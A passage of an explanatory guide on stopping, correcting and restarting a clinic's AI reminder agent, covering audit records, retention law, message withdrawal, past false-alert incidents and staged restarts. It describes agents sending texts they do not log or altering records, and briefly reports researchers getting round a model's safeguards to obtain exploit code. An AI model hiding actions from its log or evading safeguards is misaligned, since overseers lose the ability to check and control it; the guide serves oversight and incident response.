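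A second record, which other software kept outside the agent program, helped. In one set of runs, comparing the two records revealed 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 genuine records. The experiments involved coding agents on test machines, but the clinic already has a second record in the phone provider's list, which staff use to look for texts that bypassed the gate. If staff also check each of the gate's entries against that list, they can find texts that the gate admitted but the provider never received.

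Such a comparison matters most when the clinic wants to tell outsiders something like "our agent sent nothing after the stop". Zhao argues that such a claim can be checked only if it specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The clinic might instead say, "No text written by the agent went to the phone provider from the moment version 8 reached the gate until the restart." The gate's log and the provider's list would settle whether this is true.

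A single agent text in that period disproves the claim, even if other records are missing. Confirming it is harder, because the clinic has to account for every text on the provider's list. Zhao proves why the agent's own log can never be enough. Imagine two mornings on which the agent program writes identical logs, but on one of them the agent also sends a text that it doesn't log. Someone who reads only the log can't tell the two mornings apart, and so can't conclude from it that the agent sent nothing else. If the provider has lost its list for that hour, the honest answer is that nobody can know. (Zhao's method is new, and nobody has yet tested how well auditors do with it.)

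### What clinics must record and keep

HIPAA's security rules apply to most American clinics and to companies that handle patient data for them. Section 164.312(b) requires mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems with electronic patient data. An agent that reads appointments uses this data, so its system needs a log, but the section doesn't list the fields to record or mention stop switches. Another provision requires these organisations to review audit logs regularly (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021).

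HIPAA also has a six-year retention rule, which people often apply too broadly. In the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), it covers the written policies and procedures that the security rules require, and written records of any action, activity or assessment that those rules say to document. The clinic must keep each document for six years from the day it was created or the day it was last in effect, whichever is later. If the clinic's security policies say who may use the switch and the clinic replaces them in 2028, it must keep the old version until 2034.

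The six-year rule doesn't mention individual log entries, and Censinet's *HIPAA Data Retention Policies* quotes the US health department as saying that it covers only documentation the regulation requires. A clinic will produce so few state records that it can keep them all for six years without having to decide whether the rule covers them. The department also plans to amend the security rules, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) reports that the target for the final version has moved from May 2026 to July 2027, so the existing text still applies.

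In the EU, Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article prescribes particular fields only for remote biometric identification, so it doesn't specify what a clinic should put in a state record. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows no change to this article or to Article 19, which requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

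Article 26(6), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*, places the same duty on deployers such as the clinic. In both cases the period must also suit the system's purpose, and other laws, especially on data protection, may change it. If a rented agent's logs are stored on the vendor's servers, the clinic might not control them, so its contract should entitle it to a copy.

These duties take effect on the postponed dates in 2027 and 2028 and apply only to high-risk systems, which probably don't include a simple reminder agent. Technical standards for AI logs are close to completion. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* advises that an organisational chart doesn't prove human oversight, so companies need to document who reviews the system, what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention and what happened when the system misbehaved. State records provide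 much of this documentation.

### Keeping the evidence while erasing personal data

A log that keeps everything forever would conflict with data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation limits how long organisations may keep personal data and gives people a right to erasure, with exceptions such as data the law requires an organisation to keep. *AI Logging under the EU AI Act*, from datenschutz notizen, treats the AI Act's six-month minimum as a baseline for retention schedules. That minimum doesn't justify keeping every patient's messages for years.

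Most of the conflict disappears if the log contains little personal data. To prove that the stop worked, the clinic needs message numbers, versions, times and decisions. It can store names, phone numbers and message texts in a separate table with a shorter retention period. Staff should choose reasons from a list, because somebody will eventually enter patient details in a free-text field, such as "Mrs Hall has chest pain". The message numbers still count as personal data while the clinic can link them to patients, but they reveal much less if the log leaks.

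Commercial products already separate the two kinds of record. Microsoft's *Built-in Health Safeguards* describes a healthcare agent service that has audit trails and lets customers have conversation logs deleted automatically after one to 180 days. A clinic whose conversation logs come under the AI Act couldn't use even the longest setting, because it falls a few days short of the Act's six-month minimum.

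Kodathala's prototype encrypts the personal content in its log. When the retention period ends, the software clears the encrypted content, leaves the rest of the entry and adds a new entry recording that it did so. The hash chain remains intact because the software calculated each entry's hash from a hash of the content, not from the encrypted text.

A hash can reveal the content it was made from if that content has few enough possible values. There are only ten billion possible ten-digit phone numbers, for example, so a computer can hash every one and look for a match. The software should therefore add a long random value to the content before hashing it, and erase that value together with the content.

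The organisation also needs a separate way to pause automatic deletion. If the clinic normally erases message texts after 30 days, it should keep the texts of the 1,200 reminders until it has corrected the mistake and dealt with any complaints.

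## Dealing with messages that have already been sent

By 09:12 the clinic has sent 360 patients a wrong fasting instruction. The switch holds back the other 840 reminders but does not help these patients. Some have read the text, some have their phones switched off, and a few may never receive it. Staff have to work out who needs a correction and how quickly.

### What the sender knows at each stage

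A phone provider reports the progress of each text as a status. The names vary between companies, and those below come from the *Messages resource* reference page of Twilio, which sends texts and other messages for businesses.

| Status | What has happened | What the clinic still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted or queued | Twilio has received the request, and the text is waiting to go out | Whether it will go out |
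| Sent | The next phone company in the chain has accepted the text | Whether it has reached the phone |
| Delivered | That company has confirmed delivery, and so has the phone where this is possible | Whether anyone has read it |
| Read | The recipient has opened the message | Whether the recipient has acted on it |
| Undelivered or failed | The text didn't arrive, or Twilio couldn't send it | Whether the patient got the instruction some other way |

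Twilio can report "read" only for WhatsApp and RCS (a newer kind of text message with chat-app features), and only if the recipient has read receipts turned on. For an ordinary text, the last status the clinic can see is "delivered". Even on WhatsApp, a message not marked "read" may have been read, because people often read messages on the locked screen without opening them.

The clinic may also never receive a status update after "sent". According to Twilio's *Describing SMS and MMS Message Statuses*, an older help page, the status usually changes to "delivered" or "undelivered" within seconds or minutes, but another update is unlikely after 72 hours. One of Twilio's analysis tools labels a text "delivery unknown" after it has stayed at "sent" for an hour.

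Suppose that at 09:20 the provider lists 330 of the reminders as delivered, 20 as sent and 10 as undelivered. All 360 patients should get the correction. The 20 patients whose reminders are listed as sent may well have the wrong text on their phones. The 10 whose reminders are listed as undelivered probably don't, but they still need a correct reminder, so the correction has to make sense to someone who never saw the mistake.

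### When a timeout leaves it unclear whether a text went

The sending program submits reminder 360 to the provider at 09:12:00 and stops waiting after ten seconds without a reply. A timeout doesn't show whether the provider never received the request or only the reply was lost.

Normally the reply contains an identifier that the program can use to check the status later. Without the reply, Twilio's customers can instead list all messages to the patient's number on that day. If the reminder is on the list, the provider has it, but its absence doesn't prove that the request failed, because Li's experiments showed that a slow request can still take effect after somebody has looked for it.

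When it is unclear whether a reminder arrived, the next step depends on which mistake would be worse. If the reminder was correct, the program can usually send it again, since a duplicate does little harm. If it was wrong, staff should assume that it arrived and put the patient on the correction list, because an unnecessary correction may briefly puzzle someone, but without a needed one the patient could miss the test.

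### What the clinic can still withdraw

Providers let their customers withdraw very little. According to Twilio's error-code page *30409*, a customer can cancel a message while it is "scheduled", meaning Twilio is holding it until an agreed time, but not once it is "queued". Telnyx's *Cancel a scheduled message* sets the limit slightly earlier, at one minute before the sending time. At Esendex, cancelling has no effect on messages already sent or queued.

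The rule about queued messages matters because Twilio releases texts only as fast as the customer's number allows, so a large batch can wait in its queue for some time. Suppose the clinic had handed over all 1,200 reminders at 09:00 and the provider had sent 30 a minute. At 09:12 the same 840 would still be waiting, but in the provider's queue, where staff can't cancel them individually. Suspending the whole account might still stop them, since Twilio lists account suspension as one reason messages fail.

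A clinic can also set a validity period, the longest time a text may stay in Twilio's queue before Twilio drops it. The default is ten hours. With a five-minute limit, about 150 of those reminders would have gone out and the rest would have lapsed. The limit would drop correct reminders in the same way, so it is a poor substitute for the clinic's own queue. But if a clinic hands over one text every two seconds, a five-minute limit does no harm on a normal day, and it keeps wrong texts from going out hours later when there is a backlog at the provider.

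| Channel | What the clinic can withdraw | Until when |
|---|---|---|
| Text message | A text scheduled with the provider | Until it enters the provider's queue (Twilio), or one minute before the sending time (Telnyx) |
| WhatsApp | A message scheduled through Twilio | Until it enters Twilio's queue |
| RCS | A message scheduled through Twilio | Until it enters Twilio's queue |
| E-mail | A message in the clinic's own outgoing queue | Until the recipient's mail server accepts it, often within seconds |
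| Patient portal | Possibly a message that the patient hasn't opened | Depends on the portal |
| Phone call | A call that hasn't started | Until the patient answers; after that, the caller can only correct what was said |

The entries for texts, WhatsApp and RCS follow the providers' documentation. Those for e-mail, portals and calls reflect how such systems generally work, and a clinic should check them with its vendors. The portal deserves the most attention because its messages stay on a system that the clinic or its vendor runs, so the clinic may be able to withdraw them. But many portals also send an e-mail or text about each new message, and the clinic can't recall that notice.

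Software that connects an organisation directly to a phone network can sometimes withdraw a text that has already been sent. Ozeki, which makes such software, describes a command that does this after the text has reached the network's message centre but before it reaches the recipient. This could help when a patient's phone is off, but most phones receive a text within seconds, and a clinic that uses an ordinary provider may not have access to the command.

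### The false missile alert in Hawaii

People who have read a message will remember it even if the sender withdraws it, but they can then no longer check what it said. A patient wrongly told to fast, for example, needs a correction whether or not the clinic can withdraw the original message.

On 13 January 2018, Hawaii's emergency management agency warned the whole state of an incoming ballistic missile. There was no missile, and no AI agent was involved. An officer on duty sent the live alert during a drill, and later reported having believed that the threat was real. Wiley (2018), in *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*, presented the early findings of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the alert systems:

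| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:07 | The alert went out to phones, televisions and radios |
| 8:12 | The agency cancelled any further transmission |
| 8:20 | It posted on Facebook and Twitter that there was no missile |
| 8:27 | Staff met to discuss a correction through the alert systems |
| 8:31 | An official began to create the correction |
| 8:45 | The agency sent it |

The cancellation only signalled the equipment to stop repeating the alert. It didn't remove the warning from anyone's phone or send an all-clear, so people who had taken shelter at 8:07 still had the same warning on their screens at 8:13.

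The correction came 33 minutes after the cancellation, mostly for non-technical reasons. Fifteen minutes passed before staff met to discuss a correction. They then asked the federal emergency agency to agree on the type of message, which took 45 seconds once somebody there had answered the phone. Creating and sending the text took another 14 minutes. The governor could have spread the news sooner but didn't know his Twitter password. According to Wiley, the agency that sent the alert had no procedure for correcting a false one because it had never considered that it might send one.

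Wiley's account was preliminary, but the FCC's final report gives the same intervals. The first public denial came after 13 minutes, according to Benton's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*, and the correction came after 38, according to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert*. McGinnis (2018) told a Senate committee in *Hawaii False Missile Alert* that the delay had made the panic worse. The Hawaii Emergency Management Agency has since prepared a correction template and now requires two officers to sign in and validate every alert.

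If the clinic also took 33 minutes, its corrections would start at 09:45. A patient with a test at 09:30 might already be on her way home without having had it.

### Holding each message for a minute

A short delay before sending leaves fewer messages to correct. Each message waits for a fixed time after it is ready, and pressing the switch during that time catches it. If the clinic held its reminders for 60 seconds, the queue would start at 09:01 instead of 09:00. By 09:12 it would have released 330 reminders instead of 360, so the hold would have saved 30. In general,

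messages saved = sending rate × length of the hold,

up to the number that would otherwise have gone. A five-minute hold would have saved 150 and a twelve-minute hold all 360. When the appointments are days away, an even longer hold costs nothing.

This assumes that staff notice the mistake at 09:10 with or without the hold. If they notice only because a patient rings about the text, the hold delays the text, the call and the stop by a minute each. Staff then press the switch at 09:13, when 360 reminders have gone, and just as many patients receive one as would have without the hold. The hold helps only if a member of staff reads a few of the reminders before it ends.

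The clinic has to hold messages in its own queue. Twilio's *Message Scheduling* requires a sending time between 15 minutes and 35 days ahead, and Telnyx doesn't allow cancellation in the last minute before sending, so neither company's scheduling can provide a 60-second hold. The gate also has to check the switch at the end of the hold rather than the start.

In live conversations, a one-minute hold is much more disruptive and catches less. If the agent sends 500 replies a day, patients would wait a total of 500 extra minutes, more than eight hours. An exchange with six replies would take six minutes longer. Patients who hear nothing also tend to write again, so the held reply may answer a question that has since changed. A stop would catch the replies from the last minute. If each of the 40 conversations gets a reply every four minutes, that is about ten replies, most of them probably harmless.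 A patient who describes chest pain also shouldn't have to wait a minute for an emergency number.

A hold of a few seconds may still be useful. If a nurse opens a conversation and starts typing just after the agent finishes its reply, a five-second hold gives the gate time to block that reply. Patients will hardly notice the delay, since a person would take longer than that to type a reply.

In Hawaii, the officer's colleagues understood that the call was an exercise, so a visible countdown might have given them time to step in. But the agency's new rule that two people must validate each alert suits missile warnings better, because a real one can't be delayed by a minute.

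### Correcting the 360 reminders

Askern Medical Practice, a doctors' surgery near Doncaster in England, had to correct a far worse text. On 23 December 2022 it texted its patients, "Diagnosis—Aggressive lung cancer with metastases. Thanks", and asked them to fill in a form for people with a terminal illness. It had meant to wish them a merry Christmas. Again, no AI agent was involved.

The surgery sent an apology just over 20 minutes later, according to Medical Xpress' *'You have lung cancer' UK patients told in Xmas error* (2022), or about an hour later, according to BBC News' *Surgery sends cancer text instead of festive message* (2022). The reports may differ because patients received the texts at different times. It isn't clear how many people got them. The surgery had almost 8,000 patients, according to BBC's *Doncaster surgery sends cancer text instead of festive message*, but it may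 not have texted them all.

The same text harmed some recipients much more than others. One recipient, Sarah Hargreaves, was waiting for medical test results and "broke down" when she read it. The message was believable to someone expecting results, and even 20 minutes is a long time to believe it. According to BBC News, the second text explained that the first was an error and that the surgery had meant to wish patients a merry Christmas. A phone call as well would have been better for someone in Hargreaves's position, because she was still waiting for her real results.

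The clinic can do better if it decides on the steps beforehand:

1. List the recipients. The gate's log shows which reminders it let through, including any that left just after the stop. Staff add the patients whose messages timed out, and search the 40 conversations for the same wrong sentence.
2. Rank them by how soon they will act on the instruction. Patients who are fasting today come first, followed by those who would start tonight. Within each group, patients for whom fasting can be dangerous, such as people who take insulin, go to the top.
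3. Send a prepared correction in that order.
4. Phone the patients at risk without waiting to see whether the text arrives.
5. Record what happened with each patient.

Suppose that 12 of the 360 patients have their test today, 48 tomorrow and 300 later.

| Test | Patients | Correction by text | Phone call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 12 | At once | All of them, at once |
| Tomorrow | 48 | Next | Before the evening, those at medical risk and those whose text isn't marked "delivered" |
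| Later | 300 | Last | Only if the text doesn't arrive |

At 30 texts a minute, the 360 corrections take 12 minutes to send, so a patient who is fasting today might be the last to hear unless the list is ranked. Ranking gets the 12 most urgent texts out within half a minute. It makes a bigger difference to the phone calls, because at three minutes per call two receptionists can reach those 12 patients in 18 minutes but would need nine hours to reach all 360. The receptionists also have the 40 open conversations to look after, so it makes sense for one to make the 12 calls, which takes 36 minutes, while the other spends 20 minutes searching the inbox for urgent messages.

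#### What the correction should say

The correction has to name the mistake and give the right instruction. For a patient whose test doesn't require fasting, it could read: "Our text this morning about your test was wrong. Please eat and drink as usual beforehand. If you are fasting now, please eat. If you have questions, call 555 0100."

This fits in a single 160-character text. Twilio splits longer texts into parts, and not every phone or carrier puts them back together, so a patient might read the apology without the instruction.

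Patients whose test does require fasting need another version. Ordinary software can choose the version from the test type in the calendar, and the agent should not be involved. A nurse should check both versions, and a colleague should confirm the batch before it goes out. A second wrong instruction would be worse than the first, because patients would no longer know which text to believe.

The correction should come from the same number as the reminder, so it appears directly below the wrong text. Wiley criticised Hawaii's agency for issuing its correction on social media before using the alert systems that had carried the false warning. A notice on the clinic's website would have the same weakness, since most of the 360 patients wouldn't see it.

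Callers also jammed the Hawaii agency's phone lines, and some couldn't get through. If one in ten of the clinic's 360 patients makes a three-minute call, that adds 108 minutes of calls. Receptionists should make the urgent outgoing calls from a different line, such as the duty phone.

#### When the clinic can close a case

A correction marked "delivered" is probably enough for a patient whose test is next week, but the receptionist has to speak to each of the 12 patients with a test today. The receptionist notes the time of the call, whether the patient had already fasted or eaten, and what the clinic arranged, such as a new appointment or a call from a nurse. If nobody answers, the patient stays on the list and somebody tries again.

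People who receive only one apology can feel that nobody cares. One recipient of the Askern text told NPR (2022) that he had heard nothing more from the practice and wouldn't be going back. The clinic would need little time to send a short follow-up to the patients whose test had to be moved.

### Getting the correction past the clinic's own controls

The agent is still stopped while staff send the 360 corrections, so the gate has to distinguish staff messages from the agent's. A "staff" label in the message isn't safe if the agent can fill it in. The sending program should set the label itself, based on the login used to submit the message. The correction tool should accept only staff logins.

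The clinic's other controls on the agent can also interfere with corrections. The limit described earlier allows 1,320 reminders for 1,200 appointments. The agent has already sent 1,200, and 360 corrections would bring the total to 1,560, so the limit would hold the last 240. Messages from staff need a separate count, and each correction needs its own idempotency key.

If the queue sends messages strictly in order, corrections get stuck behind 840 held reminders. The sending program should move held messages to a separate list and continue with the next one. Faults like these are easy to find in a drill. With the switch set to "stop", a receptionist sends a test correction to several staff phones and checks that it arrives.

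### Bookings that the agent has changed

Gulf News points out that stopping the agent doesn't repair the records it has already changed. Suppose a patient asks at 09:05 how she could cancel her 10:00 test on Thursday, and the agent cancels it straight away. The clinic's waiting-list software offers the slot to another patient, who accepts at 09:08. Staff discover the mistake at 09:20.

The log shows the old booking, so staff could simply restore it, but then two patients would have the same appointment. An automatic undo function would make this mistake every time unless it first checked that the slot was still as the agent had left it. What staff should do depends on what has happened since:

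| Situation | What staff do |
|---|---|
| The slot is free and the patient has heard nothing | Restore the booking |
| The slot is free, but the patient has received a cancellation | Restore the booking and tell her |
| The slot is free, but nobody knows what the patient wanted | Reserve the slot and ask her |
| Another patient has taken the slot | Reserve the next suitable slot for the original patient and phone her |

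The patient who accepted the slot should normally keep it. He has a confirmation, may have taken time off work, and did not cause the mistake. If the original patient's test is urgent, a clinician should decide whether to give the slot back, and if so, somebody should ring the other patient and ask him to move. The clinic may be able to avoid this choice by adding an appointment at the end of the session.

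The waiting-list software isn't part of the agent, so it keeps filling freed slots after the stop. If the agent has wrongly cancelled 20 appointments and the software fills one slot every three minutes, half of those slots will be taken after 30 minutes. Staff should therefore block every slot the agent freed that morning before they look into individual cases.

Restoring a cancelled calendar entry doesn't undo the cancellation's other effects, which may include a deleted reminder, a released interpreter or a fee charged to the patient. Gulf News recommends checking whether a payment is pending, completed or still possible to stop, and the clinic can check the other effects in the same way. It can often cancel a pending fee but has to refund a completed one. The clinic should list the side effects of each type of booking change in advance, because a receptionist is unlikely to remember them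 all when restoring a booking.

### Liability for what a chatbot wrote

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the policy, on a page linked from the answer, didn't cover requests made after the journey. Moffatt booked two flights at full price, and the airline refused a partial refund.

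In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot. Correct information on a page the chatbot linked to was no defence, because customers don't have to check one part of a website against another.

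This ruling was on a small claim about an air fare, and it doesn't bind courts elsewhere. Air Canada didn't explain how its chatbot worked, so the chatbot may not have used a language model, but the reasoning doesn't depend on that. A clinic should expect to be held responsible for its agent's texts as it would be for its leaflets, and it shouldn't count on a correct leaflet in the waiting room to excuse a wrong text.

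A quick correction could also have prevented about half of the loss in this case, because Moffatt booked the outward flight on 11 November and the return flight on 16 November. In February an airline representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and wrote that the company had noted the issue so it could update the chatbot. That may have helped later customers, but Moffatt had already paid for both flights.

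Air Canada weakened its case by producing little evidence. It relied on contract terms that it never submitted, and it denied Moffatt's figures without offering any others. Rivers concluded that the airline would have provided evidence of a different fare if it had any. If a patient complains that she fasted for nothing, the clinic should be able to show when it sent the correction, whether the correction reached her phone, and who spoke to her.

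## Restarting the agent and dealing with held messages

By 11:00 the clinic has traced the wrong fasting instruction to an outdated leaflet and replaced it, and the manager wants to restart the agent. The gate is still holding 840 reminders with the old instruction. If setting the switch to "run" also released them, all 840 would be sent by 11:28.

Machinery has the same problem, and engineers solved it by separating the reset from the start. Under ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard for emergency stops, a stop stays in force until a person deliberately resets it, and the "reset shall not initiate machine start up." Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2006/42/EC* (2006), which a newer regulation replaces, releasing the stop button on a machine sold in the EU "must not restart the machinery but only permit restarting". Somebody then has to press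 a separate start button, which leaves time to check that nobody has a hand in the machine.

The clinic should also separate lifting the stop from releasing work. The manager first sets the switch to "run". The gate then lets through new messages from the agent only up to a limit she controls, which starts at zero. The 840 held reminders remain held.

The directive makes an exception for machines in automatic mode, which may restart on their own if this creates no danger. The clinic can apply the same exception when the gate loses contact with the switch for a few seconds and nobody has pressed anything. If a person ordered the stop, it should stay in force until a person lifts it.

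### Conditions for lifting the stop

The law gives the clinic little help in deciding when to restart. None of the forty instruments that Perez examined gives a complete account of when a stopped system may resume, who may authorise this, or on what evidence. The EU's AI Act tells a deployer when to suspend a high-risk system but not when to start using it again. For emergency orders against AI systems, Perez proposes that each order should state the conditions for resuming and who may certify that they are met. A clinic can put the same two things in its plan before anything goes wrong. Four conditions would suit this one:

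1. Staff have found the cause.
2. Someone has tested the fix. A test copy of the agent, with no connection to the phone provider, writes the morning's 1,200 reminders again. Software searches them all for the old instruction, and a nurse reads one for each type of test.
3. Staff have sent the correction to the 360 patients and dealt with the 12 who have a test today. Until then, the clinic needs its people for the phone calls and can't spare them to watch a restart.
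4. One named person is responsible for the restart and stays until it is complete. A manager who restarts the agent at 16:55 and goes home at 17:00 doesn't meet this condition.

The first condition may be impossible to meet, because nobody can always explain why a model wrote a particular sentence. An organisation could instead require proof that the risk is gone. Perez points out that the return of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the American regulator grounded in March 2019 after two crashes, depended on such proof and not on a finished accident investigation. If the clinic had never found the leaflet, it could still have restarted the reminders with a fixed, nurse-approved text for each test, letting the agent fill in only the name and time. It would also have had to stop the agent from answering questions about fasting, since the unexplained fault could reappear there.

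In the Boeing case, permission to restart was also separate from the restart itself. When the regulator lifted the grounding in November 2020, each aircraft still needed its own corrections before it could fly.

A second person may have another reason to keep the agent stopped. Say a nurse discovers at 10:15 that the agent has been sending patients to the wrong building. She presses the switch, but it is already set to "stop", so nothing changes. The manager, who knows only about the leaflet, restarts the agent at 11:00. IDEC, which makes emergency stop switches, describes a remedy for machines with several workers inside the danger zone. Each worker puts a personal padlock on the stop switch, and nobody can reset it until all the padlocks are off. Similarly, the clinic's system can record every press as a separate hold with a name and a reason, and block a restart until someone has cleared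 every hold. If the nurse has gone home, the manager needs a way to override her hold, preferably after phoning her.

The person who restarts the agent should also be able to see what it does next. Pilz, another maker of safety equipment, explains that staff may reset an emergency stop only at the device where someone triggered it, not from a central control room. The new EU machinery regulation allows a supervisor to start self-driving machinery remotely, but only if the supervisor can see the machine and its working area, directly or on a screen, and the protective devices work. A vendor's support desk usually can't see the clinic's inbox or list of held messages, so it shouldn't restart the agent unless the clinic asks it to.

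Finally, somebody has to look for work that is waiting to start. Perez notes that a clean stop has to close every scheduled task the agent leaves behind. Any task that staff overlooked can cause trouble at the restart, because some scheduling programs run missed jobs as soon as they can. Follow-up messages due at 10:00 might therefore go out when the agent restarts at 11:00. Some frameworks also repeat the last step of an interrupted task when they resume it.

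### How Anthropic's models came back in 2026

The US government's order of June 2026 led to one of the few documented restarts of a large AI service. The order affected Claude Fable 5, which anyone could use, and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, available only to a small group of trusted partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software vulnerabilities for them and written code showing how to exploit one.

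Anthropic argued that much weaker models could do the same, but it still trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks such requests. By Anthropic's figures, the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the safeguards too. Access then returned in steps:

- On 26 June the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations.
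- On 30 June it lifted the export controls.
- On 1 July Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own services, with the big cloud platforms to follow.

Until 7 July, subscribers on several plans could use only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5, though the reason may have been capacity or price rather than safety.

Perez regards this as the kind of structured reopening that AI laws almost entirely neglect, and notes that no statute required it. The clinic can copy two parts of it by having someone other than the people who made the fix test it, and by restoring access first to a small, known group of users. However, the account comes from Anthropic, which wanted its models back in service, and Anthropic doesn't mention what result at any step would have led it to withdraw them again. A clinic should decide before restarting its agent which results would make it stop the agent again.

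The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. The clinic could easily cause a similar problem. A filter that holds every reminder containing the word "fast" would stop the wrong instruction, but it would also stop correct reminders to patients who do need to fast. The clinic therefore has to include messages that should get through when it tests its fix.

### Release, discard or write afresh

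Staff can release a held message as it is, discard it, or have a new one written from current data.

Releasing the 840 reminders would repeat the morning's mistake with more than twice as many patients. If each correction takes 20 minutes, as guessed earlier, correcting them all would take 280 hours of staff and patient time. The 18 patients whom staff have phoned since 09:15 would be worse off than if they had received the reminder then, because the text would contradict the call and they would wonder which to believe.

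Automatically replacing the wrong sentence in all 840 texts before releasing them would miss any reminder in which the model had worded the instruction differently. It also wouldn't correct reminders for appointments that have changed since 09:00.

Discarding all the held messages is safe for patients who no longer need a reminder, but 800 still do. If one in 20 of those forgets the test without a reminder, 40 appointments will be wasted. Others will turn up unprepared because nobody told them to fast. Deleting the messages would also lose the list of whom to contact.

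Writing afresh avoids both problems. The held messages supply only the list of appointments, and the calendar supplies the time, place and type of test as they stand at 11:00. Software can sort the list like this:

| Held reminders | Situation at 11:00 | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | The test was due earlier this morning | No reminder; a receptionist checks whether the patient came |
| 18 | The test is later today, and staff have phoned | No reminder |
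| 12 | The patient or the clinic has cancelled | No reminder |
| 110 | The test is tomorrow | New reminder, first in line |
| 690 | The test is later, and 15 of these have moved to another time | New reminder |

Before the agent writes the new reminders, staff reject all 840 old ones in a single step. The old texts stay in the record, but nobody can release them by accident. The new reminders need new idempotency keys because the old keys are on the rejected list.

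If rejected reminders count towards the limit of 1,320, it would let through only the first 120 of the 800 new reminders and hold the other 680. Without the rejected reminders, the total would be 1,160 (360 already sent plus 800 new), so the limit would not hold any of the new ones.

Simple release is right when the stop was short and nothing was wrong with the messages. If a patient reports an instruction as wrong and a nurse finds ten minutes later that it was correct, the held reminders can go out unchanged once software has checked each one against the calendar. They should still go out at a reasonable hour. If a lost connection comes back at 23:00, for example, the clinic should hold its 200 reminders until morning.

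If the repair takes until Thursday, tomorrow's 110 patients will need their reminders before then. Staff can leave the agent off and send the reminders from ordinary software, using approved wording. This also removes the most common reason for restarting the agent too early.

### A restart in three stages

Sending the 800 new reminders at the full rate would take 27 minutes. If they contained another mistake and staff again needed 12 minutes to notice it and press the switch, another 360 patients would get a wrong text. A staged restart limits this:

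| Stage | New reminders | Check | Stop again if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, covering as many types of test as possible | A nurse compares each with the calendar before it leaves | Any reminder is wrong |
| 2 | 100 | The nurse reads each before it leaves, then staff wait 30 minutes for replies | One medical instruction is wrong, two reminders have a wrong time or place, or the provider lists a text that isn't in the gate's log |
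| 3 | 690, at 30 a minute | The nurse reads the first 30 before the rest leave | Anyone reports a specific wrong instruction, or the number of reminders exceeds the limit |

The stage sizes are a judgement and are not based on a standard. The first two stages cover the 110 patients with a test tomorrow. A person reads all their reminders because these patients would have the least time to receive a correction. At 15 seconds each, reading the 100 reminders in the second stage takes 25 minutes. The half-hour wait is three times as long as staff took to notice the mistake that morning.

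Ten correct messages are enough to show that a fault present in every message is gone, but they are much weaker evidence about a rarer fault. If one reminder in 20 were wrong, ten chosen at random would all be right about 60% of the time, while 110 would all be right less than 1% of the time. This assumes that the errors are spread evenly. A fault that affects only one type of test could still go undetected if nobody has that test tomorrow, so the first 30 reminders in the third stage should include the types of test that the nurse hasn't seen yet.

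The manager should also use the first stage to test the switch. After the agent has sent five of the ten reminders, she sets the switch to "stop" and checks that the other five stay held. If any go out, she ends the restart, even if the texts' content is fine.

With these stages, the last reminder goes out at about 12:45 instead of 11:27. None of the 690 patients in the final stage has a test before the day after tomorrow, so the delay does them no harm.

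Conversations should restart in smaller steps. Staff have taken over six of the 40 that were open at 09:12, and those six stay paused after the general restart. The agent can begin with five of the other 34, and a receptionist reads its first reply in each before it goes out. If all five replies are sound, the agent continues with the remaining 29. If one contains the old fasting instruction, the agent is still using the leaflet, and the manager stops it again.

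### Handing one conversation back

In conversation 17, one of the six, the patient had asked for an earlier appointment. At 09:13 the nurse replied that she would ask the laboratory and let him know by noon. At 11:30 he writes again with a routine question about parking, so she would like to return the conversation to the agent.

The nurse has to deal with her promise to ring the laboratory before she hands the conversation back. The agent can't make the call, and once the conversation leaves her list she may forget to make it herself. If the patient asks at 12:05 whether there is any news, the agent may apologise or, worse, make up an answer. When the nurse presses "hand back", the system should ask whether she has promised the patient anything. If she has, she can either deal with it immediately or assign it to a named colleague with a deadline. The agent can then answer the question about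 parking, while any message about the earlier appointment goes to that colleague.

Before it replies, the agent also has to read what the patient and the nurse wrote during the pause, but the transcript may be incomplete. If the nurse phoned the patient and told him to bring his old test results, the transcript won't include that unless she adds a note. In a long conversation, compaction may also drop her decision, as it dropped Summer Yue's instruction. The program should store the nurse's note separately and include it in every request to the model.

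The agent's 09:12 reply stays held. The agent writes a new one, which the nurse can read in a few seconds before it is sent. If the patient hasn't written anything that still needs an answer, the agent should send nothing until he does.
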